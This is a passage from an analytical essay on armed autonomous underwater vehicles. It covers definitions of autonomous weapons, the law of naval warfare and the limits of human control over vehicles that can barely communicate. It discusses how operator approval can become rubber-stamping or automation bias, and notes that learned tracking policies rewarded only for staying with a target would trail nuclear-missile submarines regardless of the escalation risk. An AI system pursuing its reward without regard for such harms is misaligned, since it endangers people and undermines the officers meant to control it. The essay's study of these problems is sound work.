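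Replacing "and/or" with "and" could let a strict reader exclude a weapon that attacks without identifying anything, such as the contact mine that the ICRC's definition includes. A navy could similarly try to exclude an underwater vehicle by arguing that its officers had already identified the enemy's submarine classes and the vehicle only selected among them. The reading in the United Nations transcript of the 2026 session closes most of this loophole, since a system that picks its own targets within a named class still counts. The transcript distinguishes such a class from a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified.

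The American directive makes almost the same distinction. It defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator is supervising it and could stop it, provided that it can attack without further input. This is sensible, because a person who only watches has not chosen the target. Under this rule, a navy cannot exempt a vehicle from the definition by adding an abort command.

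The Geneva wording was in dispute until the end of the talks. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the draft report's defining paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states to keep it unchanged and not to narrow its scope. UNODA's document list includes new suggestions from the chair on that paragraph, dated 31 August, three days before a revised draft circulated. The definition is not yet binding because the November review conference left open the legal status of any eventual instrument, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

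### Four cases

The three definitions agree on four simple versions of a submarine hunt, but small changes to the mission would alter some of the answers.

| Case | Autonomous weapon? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed vehicle tracks a submarine | No | Its data go straight to a weapon that fires without a human decision |
| A vehicle tracks a submarine and passes the position to a crewed ship, which attacks | No | The ship's system fires automatically on what it receives |
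| An armed vehicle fires when an officer orders it to attack a particular contact | No | The order names a type of target and an area, not a contact |
| An armed vehicle finds a submarine and fires on its own | Yes | People had already picked out that particular submarine |

An unarmed tracker would not be a weapon by itself, but the phrase "functionally integrated combination" could make it part of one. Sparrow and Lucas foresaw large arrays of networked sensors that would send targeting information directly to a few armed vehicles stationed nearby. No sensor in such an array could fire, and the armed vehicles might never detect the target themselves. Together, however, they could identify, select and engage a submarine with no human involvement, so the array as a whole would be an autonomous weapon. A state that wanted to regulate these systems would have to consider the whole network as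 well as what each vehicle carries.

When the tracker reports to a crewed ship and someone on board decides whether to attack, the system is not an autonomous weapon under these definitions, however little that person knows about the target. If the ship is too far away to hear the submarine, the officer has only the position, label and perhaps confidence score that the vehicle sends. An officer who orders the shot on that basis has selected the target in the legal sense, although the software has largely determined what the contact is. Whether this amounts to meaningful human control is a separate question from whether the system is an autonomous weapon, and a single definition cannot be expected to answer both, as some campaigners want.

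The vehicle that fires on order would be semi-autonomous under the American directive. Excalibur probably belongs in this category, given how test ranges work. But the Geneva text and the directive both refer to what a system *can* do. Two vehicles could have the same hull, sonar and torpedo, with only one carrying software for choosing targets. If its owners switched that software off and required an order for each shot, the definitions, read literally, would still make it an autonomous weapon. An inspector who examined both vehicles from the outside would find no difference, and even the owner's officers would need to trust that the setting was correct.

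The exception for targets that people have already chosen is awkward to apply under water to a vehicle that fires on its own. Suppose officers watch a submarine leave port, decide to sink it and send a vehicle after it. They have chosen that specific submarine, so the vehicle arguably falls outside the definitions. Once the submarine dives, however, the vehicle must determine on its own which of the sounds it detects a day later comes from the same boat. If it gets this wrong, it will attack an object that nobody chose. An aircraft crew following a tank by camera seldom has to identify its target again in this way. The exception makes most sense if the vehicle stays in continuous contact with its target, but neither the directive's category nor the transcript's reading clearly requires that.

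### Do torpedoes and CAPTOR settle the matter?

Navies can reply that they have used such weapons for generations. Both sides in the Second World War used homing torpedoes, which steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers, and nobody now campaigns to ban them. A submarine's crew can guide a modern Mk 48 torpedo through a wire it trails, but the torpedo also has its own sonar and can finish the attack alone.

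The history of torpedoes is a good argument for accepting a vehicle that fires on order, but it has little bearing on one that searches an area for weeks and picks its own target. A crew normally fires a homing torpedo at a contact it has already chosen, and the torpedo is autonomous only in how it reaches that contact. The American directive treats homing weapons as semi-autonomous for this reason, so long as the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target.

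The better precedent is CAPTOR, an American moored mine that releases a torpedo when it detects the sound of a submarine. Nobody decides on the individual attack, so CAPTOR appears to meet all three definitions. Versions have been in use since 1979, so states accepted an autonomous weapon under the sea decades before the present debate began. Anyone who claims that such weapons are intolerable in principle has to explain why states accepted this one.

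Sparrow and Lucas give three reasons not to rest too much on it:

- **CAPTOR stays in one place.** Its torpedo has some range, but the mine threatens only a limited stretch of water.
- **Its advertised targets are submarines.** Crews of surface ships may feel that they have little to fear. Opinion could change if people learned that similar systems were hunting ships.
- **It has not killed any civilians.** The lack of protest reflects a clean record, and the first attack on a merchant or passenger ship by an autonomous weapon could transform public opinion.

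The development of armed vehicles since 2016 has strengthened the first two reasons. Excalibur can move, and its Mk 48 can attack surface ships as well as submarines, so a merchant captain who hears that such a vehicle is nearby cannot infer from its weapon that the ship is safe. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no navy is publicly known to have fired a CAPTOR in war. Decades without a peacetime accident show that the mine does not go off at random, but not how well it distinguishes enemy submarines from everything else during a conflict.

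Sparrow and Lucas argue that ships may avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate, even if the chance of a mistaken attack is tiny. Trade depends on crews being willing to sail, so their fear matters even when it is out of proportion to the risk. Free-floating mines raise the same concern, and the law restricts them partly for that reason. Sparrow and Lucas still expect states to eventually permit armed autonomous vehicles, much as they came to permit crewed submarines after a similar argument. Their prediction gives no reason to think states would be right to do so.

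CAPTOR shows that states can accept an autonomous weapon when it stays in a known place, attacks one kind of target and operates where civilians rarely go. These conditions depend on how a navy uses the weapon, and a roaming vehicle would need limits on its area, targets and patrol time to meet them.

### What a vehicle can do without firing

A vehicle that only tracks falls outside every definition, yet it may endanger peace more than many weapons do. The most serious danger comes from tracking submarines that carry nuclear missiles. States send these submarines to sea so that some of their missiles would survive a surprise attack, but this deters an attack only while an enemy cannot find the submarines. If a rival could follow all of them continuously, it could hope to destroy them all at once, and their owner would know this. In a crisis, the owner might feel pressure to use the missiles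 before losing them, or to attack the trackers.

Small nuclear forces are the most exposed to trailing. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so one successful trail could put its whole deployed force at risk. A navy could also create this danger by accident. During a conventional war, a vehicle sent to follow enemy attack submarines may follow a missile submarine instead. Its owner may not realise this, and the other side could reasonably see it as the first step of a nuclear strike. The learned policies in the pursuit studies would not keep their distance from such a submarine, because their designers rewarded them only for staying with the target.

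A tracker can also provoke a more ordinary confrontation. It might collide with the submarine, or a nervous crew might mistake it for a torpedo. Sparrow and Lucas cite the legal scholar Rob McLaughlin's view that a foreign vehicle submerged in a state's territorial waters might justify the use of force. They add that coastal states have reason to be more suspicious of uncrewed vehicles than crewed ones, because a navy will more readily send a vehicle into danger when no crew is at risk. But the absence of a crew can also make a confrontation easier to defuse. When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines in December 2016, the two governments exchanged protests and China returned it within days. The dispute would probably have lasted longer if sailors had been on board.

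In wartime, tracking may be the decisive part of an attack. A submarine survives mainly by staying hidden, and once a navy has a reliable position, a ship or aircraft can deliver the torpedo. Peck reports that Lockheed promotes SensorMAX as a way to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from detection to attack. A rule that applied only to the final step would not cover the learned software used in earlier steps, even though that software can mistake a whale or a neutral submarine for a "hostile contact". The definitions are right to leave out vehicles that cannot attack, because they would otherwise cover every sonar set. But governments worried about nuclear stability will need another measure, such as an agreement to keep trackers out of certain waters.

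### The oceans are still hard to search

The standard reply to these fears is that the sea is very large and submarines are very quiet. If a vehicle could reliably detect a quiet submarine up to 10 kilometres away, which is a generous assumption, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. A navy would need at least 32,000 such vehicles on station at once to watch 10 million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Europe. If the range fell to 5 kilometres, it would need about 127,000. Every vehicle would also have to report what it detected without revealing its position.

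A vehicle that hears a submarine may still be too slow to follow it. A submarine on patrol at 5 knots covers about 9 kilometres an hour, so it would cross the widest part of that 10-kilometre circle in a little over two hours. The simulated hunters in Guo and colleagues' study could not keep up because their top speed was less than an eighth of the submarine's. Larger vehicles are faster, but the power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power and drains a battery quickly. Sea Hunter avoided this problem by burning diesel fuel and staying on the surface, where it was visible.

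Hunters can narrow their search because missile submarines leave from a few known bases, and some must pass through straits. Vehicles could wait there and take turns tracking a submarine, which would suit learned teamwork. The submarine's owner, working close to home, can respond by sweeping those waters, escorting the submarine out or making decoy noises. *Transparent Oceans?* (Australian National University, 2020) nevertheless concludes that advances in sensing will probably make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for better countermeasures.

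As of late 2026, navies and companies have not made public any trial in which an underwater vehicle trailed an uncooperative submarine for days, let alone one in which a fleet of vehicles followed every missile submarine of a nuclear power. But a government decides how to protect its deterrent based on what it believes a rival can do, which it will usually have to guess.

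## What does the law of naval warfare require of an attack by such a vehicle?

The law of naval warfare gives ships rights and duties, and it sets separate limits on weapons such as mines and torpedoes. An armed underwater vehicle resembles both. It can patrol and fire torpedoes like a submarine, but it has nobody on board, and its owner may be willing to lose it. Lawyers disagree about which rules apply. The answer affects where the vehicle may go, what it must detect before it fires and what has to happen afterwards.

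### Ship, warship or weapon?

By 2016 Sparrow and Lucas saw a consensus emerging that autonomous craft above a certain size are vessels in their own right, whereas a remotely piloted craft might be an extension of the ship that controls it. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought it was not yet clear that uncrewed craft were ships, and unlikely that they could be warships.

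Warship status matters because only warships have belligerent rights in a war between states, as the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains. These are the rights to attack the enemy, to stop and search merchant ships, and to enforce a blockade. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry the outward marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

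On a plain reading, an uncrewed vehicle fails this test. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, accept that reading but doubt that it is decisive. They trace the wording to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters knew only crewed ships and so cannot have meant to exclude uncrewed ones. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), arguing that a state may designate an uncrewed vehicle as a warship. He reasons that all the definitions of a warship written since governments abolished privateering in 1856 aim to secure military discipline. Privateering was the practice of licensing private shipowners to attack enemy vessels, often with criminals as crew.

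This argument is good when sailors steer the vehicle from shore, because they are under discipline and their navy can punish them. It is weaker when the vehicle chooses its own targets, because no sailor makes that choice and so discipline cannot govern it.

Expert groups disagree on the point. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (US Naval War College, 2023; second edition 2025) sides with Heintschel von Heinegg, who co-wrote it. James Kraska, another co-author, writes in *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the new edition clarifies that even a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may count as commanded by an officer and crewed by people ashore or on another ship.

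The older *San Remo Manual* dates from 1994, before anyone had to consider such vessels, and remains the current version until its revision is finished. A small group began updating it in 2019, but the pandemic disrupted the work, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. Heintschel von Heinegg reports considerable opposition in that group to treating certain uncrewed craft as warships. Some members, impatient with the pace, left to write the Newport Manual. The revision has since restarted. The United Kingdom's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* reported in May 2026 that experts had held the first of a series of meetings in San Remo in September 2025 and would next meet in Singapore later in 2026.

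Both manuals are expert opinion and bind no state, although many navies draw on them for their own handbooks. States are bound by the treaties they have joined and by customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law. There is little custom on submarine attacks. *The Silent Service* (Hart and Wallace, Lieber Institute, 2025) counts only three torpedo attacks by submarines on warships between 1945 and early 2025. Pakistan sank an Indian frigate in 1971, Britain sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, and North Korea sank a South Korean corvette in 2010. In a fourth attack, in March 2026, an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena. All four submarines had crews on board, so these attacks are weak evidence of how states would classify a vehicle without one.

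In practice, whether a vehicle counts as a weapon or a vessel may depend on its design. The Newport Manual treats the remotely controlled, explosive-laden boats that Russia and Ukraine expend against each other as weapons. Nasu and Letts similarly expect a vehicle built for a single use to count as a torpedo, but not one that its owner recovers and reuses. By that test, a vehicle that destroys itself against a ship's hull is a weapon, while XV Excalibur, which can fire a torpedo and return, looks more like a vessel.

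If a vehicle counts only as a weapon, a navy can still use it in war like any other weapon, because the state's warships have the belligerent rights and the vehicle needs none of its own. Nasu and Letts conclude that a vehicle that counts as a ship but not a warship could attack only in self-defence, or if a warship had launched it and kept sufficient control over it.

### A target that surrenders after launch

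Sparrow and Lucas use surrender to show why it can matter whether an armed vehicle is classed as a weapon or a warship. If a submarine fires a torpedo at an enemy warship and the ship surrenders while the torpedo is running, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. Firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. Suppose a navy launches an armed vehicle on Monday, and on Thursday the vehicle finds and sinks a warship that surrendered an hour earlier. If the vehicle is a weapon, the navy used it on Monday, before the surrender, but if it is a warship, it opened fire on Thursday on a ship that the law protected.

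Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a delay of days rather than hours might shake our confidence that even a vehicle labelled a "weapon" discriminates well enough to be ethical. That seems right. A torpedo's inability to recognise a surrender is tolerable because it runs for only minutes, so little can change before it arrives. A navy should not get the same tolerance for a three-week patrol by calling the vehicle a torpedo.

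The legal exception for surrender is narrow. According to *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026), an analysis in the online law journal Just Security, a warship must offer its surrender unambiguously, effectively and in time, for instance by hauling down its flag, raising a white one or taking to the lifeboats. An attacker has no duty to warn the ship or invite surrender first. A crew is unlikely to surrender to a vehicle it doesn't know is nearby, so the question of surrender is most likely to arise after a first torpedo has hit, when the vehicle has to decide whether to fire another.

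A submerged vehicle is badly placed to detect these signals, because all of them are visual. A damaged ship may also be unable to signal. Sparrow and Lucas hold that, morally if not legally, a ship that can no longer fight is not a legitimate target even if it has given no sign of surrender. They imagine that warships may one day carry a "surrender beacon" that autonomous weapons can recognise. To reach a submerged vehicle, the beacon would have to use sound, and the attacker's navy would have to trust that an enemy was not using it as a trick.

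### Precautions when no crew is at risk

Kraska (2026) points out in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law of Naval Warfare* that the rules on choosing a target are the same for a submarine as for a surface warship or a military aircraft. Hart and Wallace find this unhelpful, because a submarine that stops to look at its target may not survive. The duty to take precautions allows for such dangers, since it requires only what is feasible. The San Remo Manual, for example, calls for "all feasible measures" to find out whether anything other than a military objective is in the area of attack.

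More precautions are feasible before an attack when the vehicle has no crew to endanger. Sparrow and Lucas reason that a navy might have to make its vehicle release sensor buoys, switch on active sonar, surface for a better look, or wait for a person to authorise the attack. The strongest form of this argument gives no weight to the vehicle's survival. Asking a person would then nearly always be feasible, so fully autonomous attacks would be unethical.

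They also give two replies. The first is that a precaution that usually gets the vehicle destroyed is arguably not feasible in practice. The second is that friendly forces may be relying on the vehicle, so losing it could lead to deaths elsewhere. Both replies have some force, but they would justify less caution only where the danger to the mission is real. If a vehicle were on a quiet patrol with no enemy escort nearby, it would be hard to justify firing at a doubtful contact that it could have checked.

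Proportionality is usually simpler at sea. Just Security explains that the rule applies to the vessel as a whole, so an attacker need not count any civilians aboard an enemy warship. An attack on a submarine in the open ocean may involve no expected civilian harm to weigh. Damage to the sea is harder to assess, because currents spread the debris and marine ecosystems are complex. Sparrow and Lucas think it will probably be many years before computers can make such judgements. The manuals differ on how far the law requires them. Under the San Remo Manual, navies are to have due regard for the natural environment, while the Newport Manual recognises only specific treaty prohibitions, and only for states that have joined those treaties.

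### Mines and spent torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII is the oldest treaty that bears directly on these vehicles. Governments adopted it in 1907, after both sides in the Russo-Japanese War had laid contact mines on a scale that endangered merchant shipping. Article 1, in the text that the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, forbids three things:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after whoever laid them loses control of them;
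- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark.

Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports if the only purpose is to intercept commercial shipping.

Unlike the manuals, the Convention is binding law, but it binds only its parties, and only in wars where every belligerent is a party. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. It also does not cover modern mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetism. Haines concludes that it has still influenced customary law, and Nasu and Letts report that its basic restrictions now guide the use of naval mines in general.

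A torpedo fired by a vehicle must sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of its run, but the rule is much less clear for the vehicle itself. Nasu and Letts say the rule's purpose of protecting innocent ships could justify extending it to vehicles that a navy intends to recover. But they see no obvious moment at which a self-guiding vehicle has missed its target or finished its run. The vehicle might lose a submarine on the second day of a patrol and find it, or another one, on the tenth.

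The one-hour rule for drifting mines would be just as hard to carry over, because its effect would depend on what "control" means. If control requires being able to communicate with the vehicle, a navy loses it soon after the vehicle dives, and the vehicle would have to disarm within an hour, which would rule out nearly every submerged patrol. If programming the vehicle's limits in advance counts as control, then control lasts as long as the software works. The rule would then apply only to vehicles that had malfunctioned, which are the least likely to disarm themselves properly.

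Sparrow and Lucas derive a more practical standard from the rule that navies must record where they lay mines. Navies need these records to remove or disarm the mines after the war. A recorded position is useless if the mine can move away, so they infer that an autonomous weapon must be able to make itself harmless, either on instruction or after a set period. The set period matters more under water, because an instruction may never arrive.

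### Where a vehicle may go

In war, the location of an attack matters whether or not the vehicle is a ship, although a vehicle's freedom to travel in peacetime depends on that status.

| Waters | Passage in peacetime, if the vehicle is a ship | Attack on an enemy warship in wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Another state's territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from its coast | Innocent passage, on the surface | Unlawful if that state is neutral, lawful if it is the enemy |
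| Straits used for international navigation | Transit, and it may stay submerged | Unlawful where the strait consists of neutral waters |
| Exclusive economic zones and the high seas | Free, with due regard for others | Lawful |

The Dena case shows how wide the area is in which an attack can be lawful. The submarine USS Charlotte hit the frigate roughly 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka, far from the fighting in Iran, with a Mk 48, the type of torpedo that Excalibur has fired. The University of Western Australia's *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* notes that the attack would have been unlawful within 12 nautical miles of the coast, because Sri Lanka was neutral. Beyond that line, no rule confines a war to a particular zone. The General Belgrano was outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the Falklands when it was sunk, and Just Security considers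 that sinking lawful too.

The boundary of neutral waters is one of the easier legal limits to program into an autonomous vehicle, because it is a line on a chart. But the vehicle still has to know where it is, and satellite navigation does not work below the surface. An error of a few miles could turn a lawful attack into a breach of a neutral state's rights, so a careful navy would keep its vehicles well outside neutral waters.

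In peacetime the vehicle's status matters again, because mines and torpedoes have no navigational rights. Nasu and Letts conclude that placing a weapon in a foreign territorial sea without consent violates the coastal state's sovereignty, and that placing many could amount to an unlawful use of force. A coastal state that rejected the label "warship" might seize the vehicle, or destroy it and claim self-defence. Even if it accepted that label, it could argue that the passage of a machine able to start an attack by itself is never innocent.

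Navies with many such vehicles therefore have a reason to call them warships, but Nasu and Letts warn that this could lead more coastal states to restrict the passage of all warships, including crewed ones. Some states already want foreign warships to give notice or ask permission before passing, and more might impose such conditions if navies claimed the same right of passage for hundreds of uncrewed vehicles.

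### Merchant ships and hospital ships

An enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere outside neutral waters, even if it is unarmed or sailing home from a ceremony, as the Dena was. Under the San Remo Manual, a merchant ship becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, refuses an order to stop, or actively resists search or capture. The London treaty of 1930, whose rule governments confirmed in 1936, is stricter about how an attack may proceed. A warship or submarine may not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists.

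It is hard to see how an underwater vehicle could comply. It cannot send a party aboard a merchant ship to inspect the cargo, and it has no room for the ship's crew. Sparrow and Lucas also think autonomous weapons are poorly suited to judging whether a merchant ship is carrying enemy troops. Nasu and Letts suggest that, where a physical inspection is necessary, such difficulties may prevent these vehicles from qualifying or operating as warships. The obvious way to stay within the law is to exclude merchant ships from the target profile. This would make little difference to a navy hunting submarines, but it would defeat most of the purpose of sending the vehicle to cut off an enemy's trade.

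Some vessels are exempt from attack, including hospital ships, coastal fishing boats, rescue craft and ships exchanging prisoners of war. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires hospital ships to be white with large red crosses, and the states that operate them must notify the enemy of their names and descriptions in advance. Because a vehicle that detects ships by sound from below cannot see these markings, the navy could help it recognize hospital ships by loading the notified details before launch. Those details would not include a ship that entered service during a long patrol.

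### Survivors in the water

Article 18 of the same Convention requires the parties to a conflict, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, including enemy sailors. This duty binds states party to the Convention as treaty law and other states as customary law.

Submarines have always had difficulty with this duty because they have little room for survivors and are vulnerable on the surface. The American naval handbook therefore lets a submarine leave if staying would put it in undue additional danger or prevent it from completing its mission, but it must then report the survivors' position at the first opportunity. The ICRC's 2017 commentary on the Convention, quoted by Just Security, suggests that a submarine might release rafts, food or water. It accepts that a submarine may be unable to send a message immediately without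 revealing itself, but adds that it may be able to do so once it has moved away.

At least 87 people died on the Dena and 32 survived, according to the Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026). Experts told the agency that the attack appeared lawful but that it was not yet clear whether the submarine had done enough for the survivors. Just Security later concluded there was no breach. The frigate had sent a distress call, Sri Lankan rescuers arrived within the hour, and the Americans almost certainly knew that help was coming.

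Sparrow and Lucas again find that an uncrewed vehicle's duty to rescue survivors depends on how it is classified. Nobody expects a cruise missile to rescue the sailors it leaves in the water, and the same would probably hold for a long-range "smart" torpedo. It is harder to exempt a large vehicle that carries its own torpedoes. It could not take prisoners, but its designers could fit it with inflatable rafts or emergency beacons. Its duty to help might even be stronger than a crewed submarine's, because helping would put no crew in danger. Sparrow and Lucas expect navies to resist, since rafts take up space and releasing them could reveal the vehicle's position, and they expect other governments to object to a navy that puts a machine's safety above the lives of people in the water.

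The label matters less than this suggests, because Article 18 places the duty on the parties to the conflict, not on ships. The state that sent the vehicle must therefore do what it can even if the vehicle is only a weapon. It can't act unless it knows that an attack has taken place, and a vehicle that fires and then stays silent for two weeks leaves its own navy unaware that anyone needs rescuing. The Dena's crew had time to call for help, but the crew of a submarine hit at depth might not. The vehicle could release a small buoy that transmits the position after an hour or two, giving the vehicle time to move off. This would cost far less than a capacity for rescue, and it is difficult to argue that it isn't a "possible measure".

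### The comparison with drifting mines

Even if a vehicle obeyed all of these rules, its presence might interfere with other states' freedom of navigation. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an armed underwater vehicle may be best understood as a sophisticated drifting mine, and that the law should perhaps prohibit it for the same reason. Like such a mine, it could frighten ships away even if accidents were rare. They argue that a reluctance to sail may be more than a mistake about the risk, because it may express a moral judgement that only human beings should be responsible for decisions to kill.

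The comparison with mines is strongest on persistence and movement, since both weapons can turn up in unexpected places long after their owner has lost contact with them. It is weaker on target selection, because a contact mine explodes against any hull, whereas a vehicle is supposed to attack only what matches its target profile, however imperfectly it recognises a match. Shipowners' fear alone does not show that a weapon is unlawful. Merchant ships also avoid waters where crewed warships are fighting, and nobody concludes from this that the warships are there unlawfully. The argument from fear requires shipowners to fear autonomous weapons more than crewed ones that pose the same risk, which Sparrow and Lucas present as a possibility rather than a finding.

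The main reply is that governments came to accept submarines after a similar dispute, which Hart and Wallace describe. Some states refused to ban submarines at the Hague conference of 1899. In the First World War, German submarines sank more than 5,000 ships, including the liner Lusitania, on which 1,198 people died. Britain then campaigned for abolition, and by 1930 the United States supported it too, arguing that submarines had "revolted the conscience of the world". The conference of that year settled for the rule about putting merchant crews in safety. Several navies still waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but did not increase his sentence for it, because British and American submarines had done the same.

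This history supports the prediction that governments will accept armed underwater vehicles, but it should not reassure merchant crews. Governments accepted the submarine on a condition that navies dropped once it put them at a disadvantage, and an uncrewed vehicle could not meet that condition even if its owner wanted it to. The 1907 rule on drifting mines is a more useful precedent because it allowed the mines as long as they soon became harmless. A similar time limit for armed vehicles would let a shipowner know when an area was safe again, if the navy announced the area and the date. But enemy submarine crews would also learn from the announcement which waters to avoid.

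## Can people control a vehicle they cannot reach?

Most ways of controlling a weapon depend on messages, but under water messages are slow, carry little information and may reveal the sender. People can therefore control an armed underwater vehicle only through the few messages they exchange with it and the limits they set before it leaves. A time limit, for example, works even if nobody can contact the vehicle.

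### What a message can carry

Sound is the main way to communicate over any distance under water, because seawater absorbs light and radio. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air, according to the survey *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026). The table combines figures from that survey with those from *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations.

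| Link | How far it reaches | How much it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Kilometres | Kilobits a second, less at long range |
| Blue-green light | Usually 10 to 20 metres, 100 in the best conditions | Over a gigabit a second at best |
| Very low frequency radio | A few tens of metres below the surface | Little |
| Extremely low frequency radio | Thousands of kilometres | Bits a minute |
| Radio or satellite from the surface | Worldwide by satellite | Enough for pictures |

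Navies use the two lowest radio bands to send orders from shore stations to crewed submarines. An underwater vehicle could receive orders the same way if it came close enough to the surface, but a small one couldn't reply on these bands because transmitting on them requires an antenna at least several kilometres long.

Faster acoustic modems generally have shorter ranges. *Design and Performance Evaluation of SEANet, a Software-defined Networking Platform* (2024) lists commercial models that carry up to 62.5 kilobits a second over at most 300 metres, and slower ones from Teledyne that reach between 2 and 6 kilometres, depending on the frequency. Sound also bounces off the surface and the seabed, and Omeke and colleagues report that in shallow water the echoes can spread over more than a tenth of a second. At 1 kilobit a second, an echo delayed by a tenth of a second interferes with the signal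 sent 100 bits later.

The delay in sending messages by sound would seldom be enough to prevent a human decision. Suppose an officer on a ship supervises a vehicle 15 kilometres away over an acoustic link of 1 kilobit a second. The vehicle finds a contact and sends a question. Sound takes 10 seconds to cover the distance, so the question and answer take about 20 seconds, plus the officer's thinking time. A contact moving at 10 knots travels about 100 metres in those 20 seconds.

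The officer's lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle. One megabyte of sonar data is roughly 50 seconds of sound from a single underwater microphone. Sending it at 1 kilobit a second takes 8,000 seconds, or two hours and 13 minutes, and by then the contact has gone another 22 nautical miles. At 50 watts, which is within the range Omeke and colleagues give for modems, the transmission would use about 110 watt-hours, more than the whole battery of a compact underwater sensor holds. A large vehicle could spare the energy, but it would make noise for more than two hours.

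When a vehicle is completely out of reach, the officer's information also goes out of date. A target last seen six hours ago and moving at 10 knots may be anywhere within 60 nautical miles, an area of about 39,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than Switzerland. An officer who approved an attack based on the old report would in effect be approving an attack on whatever the vehicle next identified as that target.

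Relays can carry acoustic messages farther, but each hop adds delay and another chance of failure. In a simulation in *EDA-SALSA* (Dol, Blom and colleagues, 2023), a status request took 27 seconds to travel from a buoy to an underwater vehicle in three hops. With modems that reach 6 kilometres, a vehicle 300 kilometres away would be 50 hops from its commander. At the same pace, a message would take seven and a half minutes, which a patient commander could accept. But if each hop delivered 95% of messages at the first attempt, only about 8% would cross all 50 hops without being resent. The navy would also have to keep 49 relays working in waters where an enemy might be looking for them.

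### Why a vehicle stays silent

Sparrow and Lucas count a submersible's presence and location among its most vital secrets, and any signal it sends may reveal both. An enemy who hears a transmission at two listening posts can locate its source by crossing the bearings. If the vehicle transmits more loudly to reach a distant friendly receiver, enemies can also hear it from farther away.

Common standards add to this exposure. IEEE Spectrum's *Underwater Robots Learn a New Language, JANUS* describes a NATO signalling standard under which devices announce themselves at 11.5 kilohertz and may then switch to a faster or longer-range channel. Because the standard is open, a submarine in distress could use it to call any rescuer within range, but an enemy could listen for the signal just as easily.

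The final trial in the project of Dol and colleagues gives a fair idea of what supervision can achieve when no one is trying to avoid detection. In May 2022, teams from the project, which was funded by five European countries, placed up to 20 devices in the Oslofjord, including three underwater vehicles and two buoys with radios. Status messages reached a live map all day, although the weather worsened and a fast boat kept crossing the area. The night before, the crew had noticed a problem through a radio buoy, and they fixed it early in the morning.

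The teams wanted a vehicle to collect an image from one device and carry it to another, but the final transfer failed because it took too long at the available data rate. Many links also worked better in one direction than in the other, so a commander could receive a weapon's reports while the weapon never receives the order to stop. Dol and colleagues propose letting vehicles loiter near a receiver until a large file has gone through. This is sensible for a survey, but it would be difficult for a vehicle that is following a submarine.

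A vehicle can also communicate by raising a mast above the surface, towing an antenna or releasing a buoy. Furgolle considers none of these particularly suitable for small craft. They would give a larger vehicle a good link, but a mast or an antenna reveals its current position to an enemy.

A buoy that waits before it transmits avoids this. If the buoy waited half an hour, a vehicle travelling at 5 knots would be 4.6 kilometres away. It could still hear an answer that the buoy passed on by an acoustic modem with a range of 6 kilometres, and it could listen without making a sound itself. After an hour it would be 9 kilometres away and out of range. This looks like a workable way to consult a person discreetly, though the submarine might hear the buoy too, and the officer would be judging a report at least half an hour old.

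### Approval of each attack

The strictest form of control forbids the vehicle to fire on a contact until a person has approved that attack. This fails safely under water, because if a message is lost, the vehicle does not attack.

The value of the officer's approval depends on what the officer knows. Furgolle explains that on-board processors can classify and locate a target and send the result as a short text message. Engineers are working on richer summaries. In *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things*, Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues (2026) survey systems that extract the meaning of the data and transmit only that. They warn that the compression may discard information later needed for a different task. Software that rebuilds a picture from the summary may also fill in plausible but wrong details. An officer could then approve an attack because of a feature that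 no sensor had recorded.

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, describe two ways approval becomes meaningless. In rubber-stamping, operators accept a decision that they lack the means or time to assess. In automation bias, even experts who could assess the decision give the machine's output too much weight. An officer 15 kilometres from the contact is at risk of both, because the officer may have only the vehicle's own label to judge by.

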